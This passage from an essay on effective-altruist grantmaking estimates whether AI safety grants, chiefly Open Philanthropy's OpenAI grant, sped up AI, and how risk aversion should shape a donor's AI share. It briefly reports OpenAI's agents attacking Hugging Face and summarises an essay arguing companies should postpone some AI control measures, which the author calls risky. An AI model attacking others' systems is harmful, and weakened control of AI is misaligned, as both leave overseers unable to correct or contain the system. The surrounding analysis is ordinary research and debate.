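M has to cover the same years as f. Multiplying the grant's share of OpenAI's 2017 budget by everything OpenAI has done since would count work that Microsoft funded as an effect of the grant. If the early research helped attract Microsoft, that effect needs a separate estimate.

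The formula also assumes that a fifth of a lab's money produces a fifth of its progress. The last fifth probably produces less, because labs tend to pay for their most promising projects first. It could produce more if a shortage of cash would have stopped an important project.

### A worked estimate for the OpenAI grant

Suppose, for illustration, that Open Philanthropy's influence on OpenAI cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points, or one chance in 10,000, and that each lost month raises that risk by 0.1 points. Suppose also that f is 0.2, a little below the grant's share of donations to OpenAI. The table shows the net effect in percentage points for different values of r and M.

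| | M = 6 months | M = 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0.02 | +0.0076 | +0.0052 |
| r = 0.06 | +0.0028 | −0.0044 |
| r = 0.25 | −0.02 | −0.05 |

In the worst case, A is 0.2 × 0.25 × 12 = 0.6 months, or about 18 days. That adds 0.06 points of risk, six times as much as the grant removes. In the best case, A is 0.2 × 0.02 × 6 = 0.024 months, or less than a day, and the grant removes about four times as much risk as it adds.

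On these assumptions, the grant did net harm if it brought advanced AI forward by more than 0.1 months, or about three days. With f at 0.2, that happens when r × M is more than half a month. Tax returns give a fair idea of f, but r and M depend on what OpenAI and its rivals would have done if events had gone differently.

The possible harm in the table is also much larger than the possible benefit. A donor who thought that only the best and worst cases were possible would need to be about 87% confident in the best case for the grant to break even. For a catastrophe that would kill all eight billion people, the worst case amounts to four million expected deaths, even though the probabilities in the table are small.

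S is no easier to observe. If it were 0.1 points instead of 0.01, the grant would have done net good in every cell of the table. Someone with a firm opinion about the grant can therefore choose inputs that support that opinion. This makes the formula more useful for identifying which inputs people disagree about than for resolving the disagreement.

### Whether someone else would have paid

In 2017, Open Philanthropy wrote that OpenAI had "significant sources of revenue" besides the grant. That suggests a low r, since those donors could have given more. OpenAI's shortage of cash in 2017 and 2018 suggests a higher r. An r of 0.02 would mean that OpenAI could have replaced 98% of the money, which is hard to believe because it raised only about half of what it wanted in 2018.

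The answer also differs from year to year. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019. Its $1 billion was 100 times that year's payment from Open Philanthropy, so the last third of the grant probably made almost no difference to OpenAI's research. If OpenAI could have replaced 60% of the first two payments and all of the third, r for the whole grant would be about 0.27. If it could have replaced 90% of the first two, r would be about 0.07.

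A grant can slow a lab down, which makes r negative. Moskovitz thinks that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have turned to investors sooner. Suppose there was a 50% chance that other donors would have covered the gap, a 35% chance that OpenAI would have cut its research by the full amount, and a 15% chance that it would have found investors early and ended up with extra money equal to the grant. Then r is 0.35 − 0.15 = 0.2. If the last two possibilities were equally likely, r would be zero and the grant would not have sped up AI on average.

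The argument that the money didn't matter is a weaker defense of Open Philanthropy than it seems. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, reasoned that if the money meant little to OpenAI, Open Philanthropy must have given something else in exchange for the seat, which he thought was endorsement. Even if Moskovitz is right that early backers often get board seats, the endorsement may have helped OpenAI recruit, and the formula above doesn't include that effect.

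### How far OpenAI moved AI forward

If other labs were close behind OpenAI, M is small. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published in Transformer, notes that Google introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and that OpenAI used it to build GPT in 2018. Training a language model then took only a handful of specialised chips, so in theory a university could have made the same breakthrough. In the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano similarly called GPT's method of training on large amounts of text a natural thing to do with a transformer.

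But a lab that can build a large language model may not choose to. DeepMind had far more money than a university, yet it began its first large language model only in 2020, after Irving arrived, and might have started even later without OpenAI's example. This makes an M of several months believable for language models. The effect on transformative AI would probably be smaller, because a lab that started late could use faster chips and learn from others' mistakes.

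ChatGPT is a useful comparison because Christiano and Habryka tried to quantify its effect. Habryka guessed that it had increased investment in AI by about $10 billion, out of a 2023 total of $200 billion to $500 billion. Christiano accepted this once he understood how broadly Habryka was defining the total. He thought that a 2–5% increase in investment might bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks, and that the release of ChatGPT as a whole had brought it forward by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he thought that much of the new money would be aimed more directly at general AI than most other investment, and that ChatGPT might have greatly intensified the race between Google and Microsoft.

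Christiano had first objected that, by Habryka's reasoning, the separate causes of AI investment would add up to far more than the total investment. Anyone estimating M should check for the same problem, since it is easy to credit each famous model with most of the progress in AI. But Christiano later pointed out that such effects needn't add up to the total, because some increase investment and others reduce it. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, 100 independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100².

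If ChatGPT, the most successful AI product of its time, brought advanced AI forward by one to 16 weeks, then 12 months looks high for everything OpenAI did from 2017 to 2019, before GPT-3. Two to six months seems more reasonable, and r was probably between 0.1 and 0.25. With f at 0.2, the money would have brought AI forward by 0.04 to 0.3 months. The net effect then runs from +0.006 to −0.02 points, so the grant could still have done either net good or net harm.

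### What other people have guessed

The best-known numbers for the grant come from an online discussion of Remmelt (2023), *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*, which asked what would have happened if safety donors hadn't backed DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, commented that he thought making OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment would easily justify making the race 0.001% faster. If transformative AI was 20 years away, a 0.001% speed-up would bring it forward by less than two hours. At 0.1 points of risk per month of speed-up, that adds 0.00024 points, which almost any real benefit would outweigh.

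The 0.1% speed-up that the sceptic, Nick Laing, had in mind adds 0.024 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. If that chance is 10% and OpenAI accounts for a fifth of it, 5% more focus on safety would have to cut the risk from OpenAI by 1.2% to make up for the speed-up. Laing said he didn't know how much difference such a focus makes inside a company that mainly works on capabilities, and that a decent counterargument could reverse his view.

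Greenblatt's other estimate is more worrying for donors. He thought that people with effective altruist or longtermist motives who worked at OpenAI had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years, while the effect of the money was "relatively tiny". (Longtermists give great weight to the distant future.) He added that most of these people would have worked at OpenAI without the grant, and that other people he talked to gave lower estimates.

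To include this, the formula needs another term:

A = f × r × M + e × L

L is the number of months by which such staff sped up AI, and e is the share of that effect that the grant caused by encouraging them to join or stay. On Greenblatt's figures, an e of only 0.3% to 1.7% would be enough for recruitment alone to cancel the assumed benefit of 0.01 points. Amodei and Christiano already worked at OpenAI when Open Philanthropy announced the grant, so it didn't recruit the two best-known examples. But the grant would not need to have influenced many others for e to reach 1%.

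Christiano's estimates give reason to doubt the top of Greenblatt's range. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano guessed that he sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent while he was at OpenAI, which fits his estimate of a few days. He also guessed that he was among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not among the top ten. If he sped up AI by four days, a total of six months would require about 45 people with the same effect, and three years would require about 275. A few people, such as Amodei, probably contributed far more than Christiano, who also had some reason to underestimate his own part. Six months is therefore believable, but three years is hard to accept.

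### Testing the benefits in the same way

If a grant did little harm because someone else would have funded the work, it may have done little good for the same reason. When Christiano argued that other researchers would eventually have developed RLHF, a commenter replied that in that case his work had been neutral at best. Christiano answered that doing things sooner and in a different way still matters. He was right, but that applies to harms as well as benefits.

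Alignment research at OpenAI did not depend on Karnofsky's board seat. Christiano began his work on RLHF there in 2017, and Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him to use feedback from real people instead of simulated feedback. Karnofsky may have helped this work continue or grow, but S should include only the difference he made.

Relying on announcements can also lead to overestimates of S. In Remmelt's discussion, one reader said the grant had been worthwhile because OpenAI had just promised 20% of its computing power to alignment over the next four years. Another reader pointed out that the promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had already secured, while the amount used to train leading models was growing about 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, a fifth of the 2023 level would be less than 0.1% of the 2027 level.

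*Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, an essay from September 2026, argues that AI companies have commercial reasons to invest in safety, such as protecting their brands and avoiding lawsuits. They will therefore keep spending on it until another dollar spent on safety is worth no more to them than another dollar spent on capabilities. On this account, if a donor pays for safety work that companies would find useful, the companies can do less of it themselves, and total safety work hardly changes. The donor may even do slight harm, because the companies can spend the savings on racing. If the donor publishes the research, every company that uses it saves money.

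The essay sensibly allows that people who care about catastrophe may do the work better than people who only want good scores on safety tests, and that some companies may spend more on safety than is profitable. The savings are also small because companies' safety budgets are small. According to the essay, ignoring this effect hasn't misled donors much so far, since companies used to have little commercial reason to do work relevant to catastrophe. The essay argues that this changed after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

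The essay also describes a thermostat-like effect. Visible accidents make companies, governments and the public more aware of the risk, so they put more effort into safety. Accidents then become less common, which reduces awareness and, in turn, effort. A donor who prevents small accidents may therefore also prevent the laws or treaty that those accidents would have prompted.

Suppose a donor pays for research that would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points, but companies would have achieved 80% of that anyway, so S is 0.01 points. Suppose the research also prevents an accident that had a 0.2% chance of leading to a treaty, and the treaty would have cut the risk by five points. Losing that chance raises the expected risk by 0.01 points, so the research has no net benefit even if it did not speed up AI at all.

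Because of the thermostat effect, the essay suggests that companies shouldn't yet adopt some methods of AI control, which means limiting the damage an AI system could do if it turned against its developers. It argues that these methods mainly hide warnings while AI is too weak to take over the world, but become essential once AI could take over without them. This advice is risky because nobody knows exactly when AI will become that capable, as the essay partly acknowledges. Accidents also hurt people, and a government may respond with a law that deals with hacking but ignores the danger of losing control of AI. The essay offers a model but no measurements, so the effect it describes could change S a lot or hardly at all.

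Its advice about what to fund is easier to accept. The essay says donors should be wary of paying for work that an AI company might well produce itself within a few months. It instead recommends funding ambitious alignment research that companies have little reason to do, ways to check whether countries are complying with an AI treaty, and political campaigns. It acknowledges that companies might respond to the campaigns by spending more on lobbying, but notes that this would at least cost them money and that the public distrusts AI companies.

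### Whether faster progress is harmful

The estimate so far assumes that each lost month adds 0.1 points of risk, but this figure, h, may be much lower, or even negative. Christiano thought that bringing ChatGPT forward by a week had done little harm, because people were doing so little each week in 2018 to reduce the risk. He expects most useful safety work to happen when researchers can study systems that are close to being dangerous.

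This is a good argument if safety work depends mainly on how advanced AI is, because a speed-up in 2018 then only shortens a period when few people were working on safety. But elections, legislation and the training of researchers depend more on the calendar, so for them the week is lost at the end, when many more people are working on the problem. If Christiano is right and h for a 2017 grant was 0.01 instead of 0.1, the net effect is positive in every cell of the table.

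The effect of delay may also depend on how soon AI would otherwise arrive. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* estimates that the future would be worth 30–50% more if advanced AI arrived after a medium length of time than if it arrived soon, and 55–90% more than if it arrived late. An early arrival makes it more likely that a few people will seize extreme power, while a late one gives authoritarian governments, such as China's, more influence. On these figures, delaying AI would help up to a point and then do harm, and an early arrival would be at least slightly better than a late one. But the estimates compare whole futures that could differ in many ways besides timing, so they are weak evidence about the effect of a one-month delay.

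Some people completely reject the usual argument for delaying AI, which is that extinction would destroy an enormous future, so even a small reduction in risk justifies a long wait. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* argues that if AI replaced humanity, intelligence from Earth could still spread across the universe. It accepts that this would be a disaster for the eight billion people now alive, but argues that the loss would be theirs and not the distant future's.

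For someone who accepts this, speeding up AI is good if it would save more people now alive than it would put at risk. About 170,000 people die every day, or a little over five million a month. If advanced AI could prevent all of those deaths as soon as it arrived, bringing it forward by a month would save about five million people. At 0.1 points a month, the added risk would cause eight million expected deaths, so faster progress would still be harmful. Lives saved and expected deaths are equal when h is about 0.065, but the true threshold is lower because AI would surely not end all deaths at once. Rejecting the argument about the distant future therefore makes faster progress look better, but doesn't show that it is good.

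### Whether past harm predicts future harm

A grant like the one in 2017 would buy far less research today. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by 2026, and $30 million is about 0.02% of that. Even if the company as a whole sped up AI by a year, and nobody else would have supplied the money, the grant would account for about two hours of that year. The guesses about ChatGPT give a similar result. If $10 billion of extra investment speeds up AI by between one and 16 weeks, $30 million speeds it up by between half an hour and eight hours.

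An hour lost now may matter more than one lost in 2017, because many more people work on safety and dangerous systems may be closer. But even if each lost month now added a percentage point of risk, losing two hours would add less than 0.003 percentage points. The money would also buy less influence, since a company with that much capital has little reason to offer a board seat for it.

People and reputation haven't become easy to get in the same way. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI's business, has appointed Christiano to its board and its Safety and Security Committee. He will attend the business's board meetings without a vote. He may well make OpenAI safer, and he brings experience from the US government's centre for AI standards. But his appointment also gives OpenAI the support of one of the most respected people in alignment, which it couldn't have got from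 another investor.

A donor who encourages people like him to join a lab could therefore still do serious harm. If those people sped up AI by one day, and each lost month added a percentage point of risk, they would add about 0.03 points, more than ten times as much as a $30 million grant would. Labs now employ so many people that a typical recruit would have a far smaller effect, though a few exceptional recruits might have one this large.

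The OpenAI grant is therefore a poor guide to most AI safety grants made today. For a grant to study treaties or train officials, f is zero, and the grant can speed up AI only through ideas, staff or reputation. Transformer reports that AI companies increasingly do their own work on making models safe, so a donor who funds similar research is now more likely to waste the money than to speed up AI. The OpenAI grant is a better guide to grants that make a lab look responsible or persuade talented people to work there, because those can still supply something the lab couldn't easily buy.

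## When doubt about the sign justifies a smaller AI share

A donor who has tried to estimate a grant's effects may still not know whether it would do good or harm. The right choice then depends on how they make decisions under uncertainty. Suppose an AI grant has a 60% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 8 units of harm, while the same money given to another cause, such as malaria prevention, would certainly do 1 unit of good.

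### Maximising expected value

The AI grant's expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8 units. A donor who maximises expected value therefore prefers it to the other cause, and would be equally happy with an AI grant that was certain to do 2.8 units of good. The possible harm matters to this donor only because it lowers the expected value from 6 to 2.8.

Such a donor gives everything to AI until the best grants run out and the next one is worth less than 1 unit, and then gives to the other cause. The donor sets no cap on AI's share, which might end up at 20% of the budget or 90%.

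Doubt about the sign can still reduce AI's share by lowering the estimated value of AI grants. If the chance of harm is 50% instead of 40%, the AI grant is worth 1 unit, the same as the other cause. Above about 56%, its expected value is negative. A donor who reads about OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that harm is more likely could reasonably move a lot of money out of AI.

### Counting harm more heavily

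Many people think causing harm is worse than failing to do an equal amount of good. A donor who counts harm double would score the AI grant at 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 16 = −0.4 and give AI nothing. The AI grant beats the other cause only if the donor counts harm less than about 1.56 times as heavily as good. The donor therefore gives AI either the whole budget or nothing, depending on how heavily they count harm, so this rule does not produce a cap either.

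If the donor instead counts harm double only when their giving as a whole does harm, the best AI share becomes one ninth of the budget, or about 11%. At that share, a failed AI grant does 8/9 of a unit of harm and the rest of the budget does 8/9 of a unit of good, so the total is zero. With any larger share, a failed AI grant would make the donor's giving harmful overall.

But this limit depends on letting the good done by malaria grants cancel the harm done by AI grants. Someone who counts harm double because they think endangering people is wrong probably won't accept that saving other people makes up for it.

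### A penalty that produces a limit

Investors often accept a lower average return in exchange for less variation. A donor could do the same by subtracting a penalty from the average result based on its variance, the average squared distance from the mean. For the AI grant, the variance is 0.6 × (10 − 2.8)² + 0.4 × (−8 − 2.8)² = 77.76. The other cause has no variance because its result is certain.

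If the donor gives a share *a* of the budget to AI:

1. The expected value is 2.8*a* + 1 × (1 − *a*) = 1 + 1.8*a*.
2. The variance is 77.76*a*², because halving the AI share halves every deviation from the mean and so divides the squared deviations by four.
3. With a penalty weight of 0.02, the score is 1 + 1.8*a* − 0.02 × 77.76*a*², or 1 + 1.8*a* − 1.5552*a*².
4. Raising *a* slightly adds 1.8 to the expected value and 3.1104*a* to the penalty, for each unit of increase. The score is highest where these are equal, at *a* = 1.8 ÷ 3.1104, or about 58%.

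| AI share | Expected value | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 1.45 | 0.10 | 1.35 |
| 58% | 2.04 | 0.52 | 1.52 |
| 75% | 2.35 | 0.87 | 1.48 |
| 100% | 2.80 | 1.56 | 1.24 |

The penalty limits the AI share because it grows with the square of that share, while the expected value grows linearly. The first AI grants add little to the penalty, and later ones add progressively more. In this example, the donor gives up 27% of the expected good to reduce the variation. Even so, giving everything to AI scores higher than giving AI nothing.

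The 58% figure is very sensitive to the inputs. The best share falls to 28% if the AI grant's chance of success is 55%, and rises to 92% if it is 65%. A penalty weight of 0.04 would halve the share to 29%, and any weight below about 0.012 would give AI the whole budget. Donors who want a fixed limit because they don't trust their own estimates can't get one from this calculation, since it relies on those estimates.

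The calculation also assumes that all the AI grants succeed or fail together. If the donor divides the AI money equally between two grants with independent results, the variance halves and AI gets the whole budget again. With many grants, AI gets the whole budget unless the correlation between their results is above about 0.58, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they always move together. To justify a cap with this argument, a donor has to show that AI grants share a flaw, such as a mistaken belief that safety work at leading companies makes them safer.

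### What could justify the penalty

Investors have good reason to dislike variation in their returns, because an extra dollar matters less to someone who is already rich. A reader of *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, a study by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, objected that this reason does not apply to non-financial losses. This is a good objection when outcomes are counted in lives. The thousandth person a donor saves has as much to lose as the first, so there is no obvious reason to value that rescue less.

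In *Should we give to more than one charity?*, Snowden (2019) argues that people may take or avoid risks with their own welfare as they please, but that when a choice affects other people, a donor should maximise those people's expected welfare. In simplified cases, this means giving to only one charity. Snowden (2015) allowed that avoiding risk in the short term might help donors stay motivated to give.

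A foundation could make a similar argument about its ability to keep operating. It might be embarrassed by one failed AI grant, but if 90% of its giving turned out to be harmful, it might lose staff, partners and influence. These losses could well grow faster than the AI share. But the foundation should try to estimate them, and they might not justify a weight anywhere near 0.02. They also depend on how people react to a failure, so a foundation that had explained the risks openly might lose less.

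Distrust of one's own estimates is a weaker justification. A donor who suspects that they are too optimistic about AI should lower the estimate, because a penalty for variance is a roundabout way to correct an average that is too high. If they lower the estimate from 2.8 to 1.5, expected value still favours AI, but at 0.9 it favours the other cause.

Diminishing returns can produce the same limit without any penalty. Suppose the value of the next AI dollar starts at 2.8 and falls steadily to about −0.3 when AI has the whole budget. A donor who maximises expected value would also stop at 58%, where the next AI dollar is worth 1. For a large funder, falling returns are much easier to defend than a dislike of variation, because the funder can judge how good its rejected grants were.

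### Fear of doing harm and fear of a bad world

Counting harm double and penalising variance are both forms of difference-making risk aversion, which means giving extra weight to the chance that one's own action makes things worse. A donor could instead be averse to bad outcomes for the world, whoever causes them. These two attitudes can lead to opposite decisions about AI.

Suppose there is a 60% chance that advanced AI will be hard to control, and the AI grant does its 10 units of good only in that case. If AI turns out to be easy to control, the grant does 8 units of harm, perhaps by encouraging needless rules that delay new medicines. A donor who gives double weight to outcomes in the hard-to-control case scores the grant at 2 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 8.8. The other cause does its 1 unit of good in both cases, so it scores 2 × 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.6. The double weight raises the AI grant from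 2.8 times as good as the other cause to 5.5 times as good.

The result reverses if the grant helps only when AI is easy to control and does harm only when AI is dangerous. With the chance that AI is easy to control now at 60%, the grant scores 0.6 × 10 − 2 × 0.4 × 8 = −0.4, while the other cause scores 1.4. A donor who fears catastrophe therefore needs to ask when an AI grant is likely to backfire. Speeding up AI does most of its damage if AI is dangerous, but that is also when safety research is most useful. If the good outweighs the harm in those cases, fear of catastrophe is a reason to spend more on AI safety.

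Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the desire to make a difference* that difference-making risk aversion conflicts with benevolence, meaning the desire for the world to be better. They accept that aversion to bad outcomes for the world can count for or against spending on catastrophic risks, though they say one might expect it to strengthen the case for spending.

One of their examples involves a fair coin. If the donor does nothing, the world will be worth 10 on heads and 0 on tails. Option A adds 10 either way. Option B adds nothing on heads and slightly more than 20 on tails.

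| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| World if the donor does nothing | 10 | 0 |
| World with option A | 20 | 10 |
| World with option B | 10 | Slightly more than 20 |

Under both options, the world has a 50% chance of being worth 10. Otherwise, it is worth 20 under A and slightly more than 20 under B. Someone who cares only about how good the world is should therefore choose B. But a donor who dislikes risk in their own contribution may choose A, because A is certain to make a difference and B has a 50% chance of making none. If this donor scored each contribution by its square root, they would choose A unless B added more than 40 on tails.

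In another of their examples, two donors each choose between a safe project and a risky one. The safe project saves two lives but does a small amount of harm. The risky project saves either four lives or none, and if both donors choose it, exactly one will succeed. Donors who are averse to risk in their own contributions may both choose the safe project and save four lives while doing some harm. If both had taken the risk, they would have saved four lives with no harm. AI donors could make the same mistake if each avoids a research approach that might fail, even though the approaches are so different that one is bound to work.

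Greaves and colleagues conclude only that caring about one's own contribution isn't purely benevolent, not that it is wrong. They leave open whether other moral considerations might matter, the obvious one here being a duty not to cause harm. Many people believe that a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five others, and a donor with similar beliefs could refuse to fund work that has a 40% chance of increasing the risk of a catastrophe. That is a respectable position, but it's a reason to avoid such grants altogether, and it doesn't explain why they would be acceptable below 58% of the budget.

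A donor could also treat difference-making risk aversion as a practical rule, on the grounds that they know more about what their own money does than about the state of the whole world. This works fairly well for malaria nets but badly for AI grants, because the effect of the donor's money is what is in dispute.

Caring about one's own contribution may not reduce spending on AI. *Better difference-making views* considers several versions of this concern, most of which could support risky bets on the long-term future more strongly than expected value does. Most also allow the choice between two grants to depend on whether a third is available, which many donors would find hard to accept.

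### Rethink Priorities' numbers

Rethink Priorities modelled how different kinds of risk aversion change the value of giving $1,000 to various causes. The table shows some of its results as powers of ten. A score of 3 means at least 1,000 units of good, and a score of −5 means more than 100,000 units of harm. The units can differ between columns, so scores are best compared within a column.

| Project | Expected value | Averse to failing to avert a catastrophe or causing one | Slightly cautious about effects on risk | Very cautious about effects on risk | Averse to bad outcomes for the world |
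|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier work on existential risk | 5 | −5 | 3 | −5 | 4 |
| Safer work on existential risk | 4 | −3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Cage-free campaigns for hens | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Existential risks are those that could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's future. The estimates for the two projects in the table are based on the assumption that preventing such a disaster has benefits lasting 10,000 to 100,000 years. The riskier project has a larger expected effect, but it is less likely to have any effect and more likely to backfire.

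The scores depend heavily on what counts as making a difference. In the second column, a project does good only if it averts a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. Almost no single grant will do that, so even moderate risk aversion makes both projects score worse than doing nothing. In the next two columns, lowering the chance of a catastrophe counts as good in itself, and the donor gives extra weight to pessimistic estimates of how much a project lowers it. The safer project scores higher than the hen and malaria charities at both levels of caution, while the riskier one scores as very harmful if the donor is very cautious.

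This suggests that a cautious donor has more to gain from choosing AI grants that are unlikely to backfire than from limiting AI's share. Under a cap, the donor could still spend all of the permitted share on the riskier project. The final column also weakens the case for a cap, because the riskier project still scores highest for a donor who fears bad outcomes for the world.

Rethink Priorities also describes how much risk aversion it takes to reject existential risk work, using a choice between certainly saving 10 people and a small chance of saving 1,000. Someone who maximises expected lives saved would need at least a 1% chance to take the gamble. Someone who would need at least a 3% chance would reject all of the existential risk projects in the study, if averting a catastrophe is the only thing that counts.

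The same person might accept the AI grant in the running example. Suppose they discount chances of a better result by raising each probability to a fixed power, chosen so that 3% counts as 1%. A 60% chance then counts as about 51%. The grant will do no worse than −8 and has a 60% chance of doing 18 units better, so its score is −8 + 0.51 × 18, or about 1.2, which is slightly better than the other cause's score. Someone who needs a 5% chance of saving the 1,000, rather than 3%, would score the grant at about 0.2 and reject it. In the example, this way of discounting also gives AI either the whole budget or nothing.

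The study's numbers warrant some caution because the projects represent existential risk work in general, not AI grants in particular, and many of the inputs are guesses. The model also ignores diminishing returns and covers only a small amount of spending at one time, so it can show that attitudes to risk matter a great deal, but not what share of a large budget should go to AI.

### When no probability seems justified

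So far the donor has known that the chance of success is 60%. Some philosophers think that people often have no good grounds for any precise probability, because the long-term effects of their actions are so hard to predict. They call this cluelessness.

Hilary Greaves, one of the four philosophers above, distinguishes simple cases from complex ones. Helping someone cross the road could change who is born centuries from now, but there is no reason to expect that to be bad rather than good, so the helper can ignore the effect. An AI grant is a complex case because there are specific reasons to expect it to make AI safer and others to expect it to speed up AI development, and nobody knows how to weigh them against each other.

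A clueless donor might think that any chance of success between 30% and 80% is reasonable. The expected value of the AI grant then runs from −2.6 to +6.4, while the other cause is still worth 1, so the AI grant is better on some of these probabilities and worse on others. If the donor rejects an option only when another is better on every reasonable probability, they may choose either one. Andreas Mogensen, another of the four, has argued that cluelessness combined with a rule like this undermines many of the cause rankings that effective altruists have proposed.

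A very cautious donor could instead judge each option by its lowest reasonable expected value. AI would then score −2.6 and get nothing. A less cautious donor might average the lowest and highest values, which gives +1.9, and AI would get everything. Neither approach gives AI a limited share in this example.

The cautious donor's conclusion also depends on the other cause being certain to do 1 unit of good, but only its direct effects are certain. A malaria grant that saves children's lives also affects population, economic growth and how many animals people eat, and these effects could last for centuries. Greaves and colleagues note that the further effects of such work are at least as ambiguous as those of work on existential risk, and plausibly more so. If the malaria grant's indirect effects could be worth anything from −5 to +5, its total value could be as low as −4. The cautious donor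 would then prefer the AI grant, unless indirect effects widened the AI grant's range by a similar amount.

More recent work by Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton makes the problem look worse. DiGiovanni emphasises that people can't list all the important ways the future might go, so they may leave out the possibilities that matter most. This applies to both AI and malaria grants.

DiGiovanni and Clifton have also worked on a possible solution called bracketing, in which donors set aside the effects they are clueless about and decide based on the rest. This could favour malaria prevention, because donors can be fairly confident that nets will protect particular children, whereas an AI grant may have few effects that anyone can predict with confidence. Bracketing is probably the best argument from cluelessness for preferring other causes. But it requires donors to ignore what may be by far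 the largest consequences of both grants. It also implies that they should give AI nothing if none of the remaining effects favour the AI grant.

### A grantmaker's doubts and a donor's refusal

The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports AI safety and other work meant to improve the long-term future, once discussed this problem openly online with a possible donor. He wrote that he would give the fund $300,000 to $400,000 that day if he weren't worried that AI safety was a front for advancing AI capabilities. He thought this was at least partly true, and mentioned that some people connected with the fund had ties to Anthropic.

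One of the fund's grantmakers, giving a personal opinion, replied that they could not convince him a donation would definitely do net good, because that wouldn't be true. The grantmaker doubted that any action meant to improve the long-term future could have more than a 70%, or perhaps even a 60%, chance of being net positive. They also admitted that the fund had not tracked its harmful grants well but was working on it.

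The percentages alone aren't enough for a donor to decide whether to give, because the decision also depends on how bad the failures are. The AI grant in the running example has only a 60% chance of doing good, but its expected value is still well above the other cause's. At 60%, a grant breaks even if the harm it might do is 1.5 times as large as the good. At 70%, it breaks even if the harm is about 2.3 times as large.

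The grantmaker compared the fund's grants to tossing many coins that are slightly biased towards a good result. With enough independent grants, the total would very probably be positive. But the grantmaker thought the results were highly but not perfectly correlated, and that one very bad grant could cancel out the benefits of all the good ones. They also warned that their probabilities were not robust.

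Another of the fund's managers, who was more optimistic, argued that people in the AI safety community made nearly all their capabilities advances while trying to advance capabilities, with early work on RLHF as the only exception. The manager guessed that research aimed at a goal is about ten times as effective as research that contributes to it by accident. If so, a typical safety project does far more for safety than for capabilities. This is a good defence of independent research, but a weaker defence of grants that train people who later take capabilities jobs.

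The same manager thought the fund's shortage of money was probably pushing more researchers to join Anthropic, because they had few other places to work on safety. If this is right, the donor's refusal could have sped up AI. The donor can't be sure that keeping the money is safer without estimating what the researchers would do if they weren't funded.

The donor gave the fund nothing because he thought its work might be harmful on balance. He did not need a cap to justify that decision. If he still wanted to reduce the risks of AI, he could have looked for projects less likely to help companies build more capable models. The grantmaker accepted that a donor with good judgement, access to promising projects and a strong focus on avoiding this kind of harm could probably avoid it better than the fund did.

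### De Kock's case for diversifying

After two years working only on AI safety, Johan de Kock argued that people in the field should reconsider. He thought nobody could be confident that AI safety was good, though he did not claim it was bad. He gave Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI as an example of how hard it is to predict the effects of trying to help.

Besides the risk of speeding up AI, De Kock worried that humanity, if it survives and settles other planets, might take factory farming with it. He pointed out that people kill about 100 billion animals a year, most of them raised on factory farms. People who think preventing suffering matters much more than creating happiness might therefore regard even a successful AI safety grant as harmful. De Kock was unsure which moral view was right, so he recommended dividing money, time and influence among several plausible ones, giving more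 to those that seemed more likely to be true or had more at stake. He based this partly on Karnofsky's case for worldview diversification.

A reader replied that this might make sense for a funder as large as Open Philanthropy, but not for an individual who wants to do as much good as possible. An individual gives too little to run into diminishing returns. Someone who gives $10,000 a year to AI safety will not use up the good opportunities in a field that spends hundreds of millions, so if the first dollar is worth 2.8 units, the last will be too. The reader also thought that protecting against losses matters to an investor but not to someone maximising expected value. The reader was happy for the community as a whole to diversify, with each person specialising in one cause.

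This is a strong reply for anyone who accepts expected value. An individual who wants society to divide its money more evenly among causes should look at what everyone else is funding and give to the most neglected cause. That might mean giving everything to AI safety, or nothing. Putting 20% of a small budget into AI safety would do very little to balance society's total funding.

Another reader defended de Kock, saying he was questioning whether anyone can calculate expected value at all. If people don't know which moral view is right or what the long-term effects will be, the reply about diminishing returns misses his point. But this defence makes it harder to say how much each cause should get. De Kock wanted to divide money partly according to how likely each view was to be right, and a donor who can't estimate the effects of AI grants may not be able to estimate those probabilities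 either.

A third reader noticed that de Kock sometimes seemed to think AI safety was slightly more likely to be good than bad, and sometimes seemed to think nobody could tell. Only the first position supports giving AI safety part of the money, because a donor who has no idea whether a cause is good or bad has no more reason to support it than to support its opposite.

De Kock accepted the criticism and said he was closer to the second position. Although he had set out to argue for giving AI a smaller share, he agreed that, on this view, AI safety should get no weight in his own portfolio, and that even specialising in it on behalf of a wider community would not make sense.

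## Whether other causes protect against AI grants that backfire

A donor who keeps making AI grants despite these doubts may hope that grants to other causes will make up for any harm. That requires a hedge, meaning grants that do well when AI grants do badly. An ice cream shop can hedge against rain by also selling umbrellas. Selling bread would make the shop depend less on ice cream, but it wouldn't sell more bread when it rains.

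The donor puts half the budget into the same AI grant as before, which has a 60% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 8 units of harm. The table shows the total result for different uses of the other half.

| Use of the other half | AI grant succeeds | AI grant backfires | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| More of the AI grant | +10 | −8 | 2.8 |
| Left unspent | +5 | −4 | 1.4 |
| Global health: +1 in either case | +5.5 | −3.5 | 1.9 |
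| A true hedge: +6 if the AI grant backfires, −1 if it succeeds | +4.5 | −1 | 2.3 |

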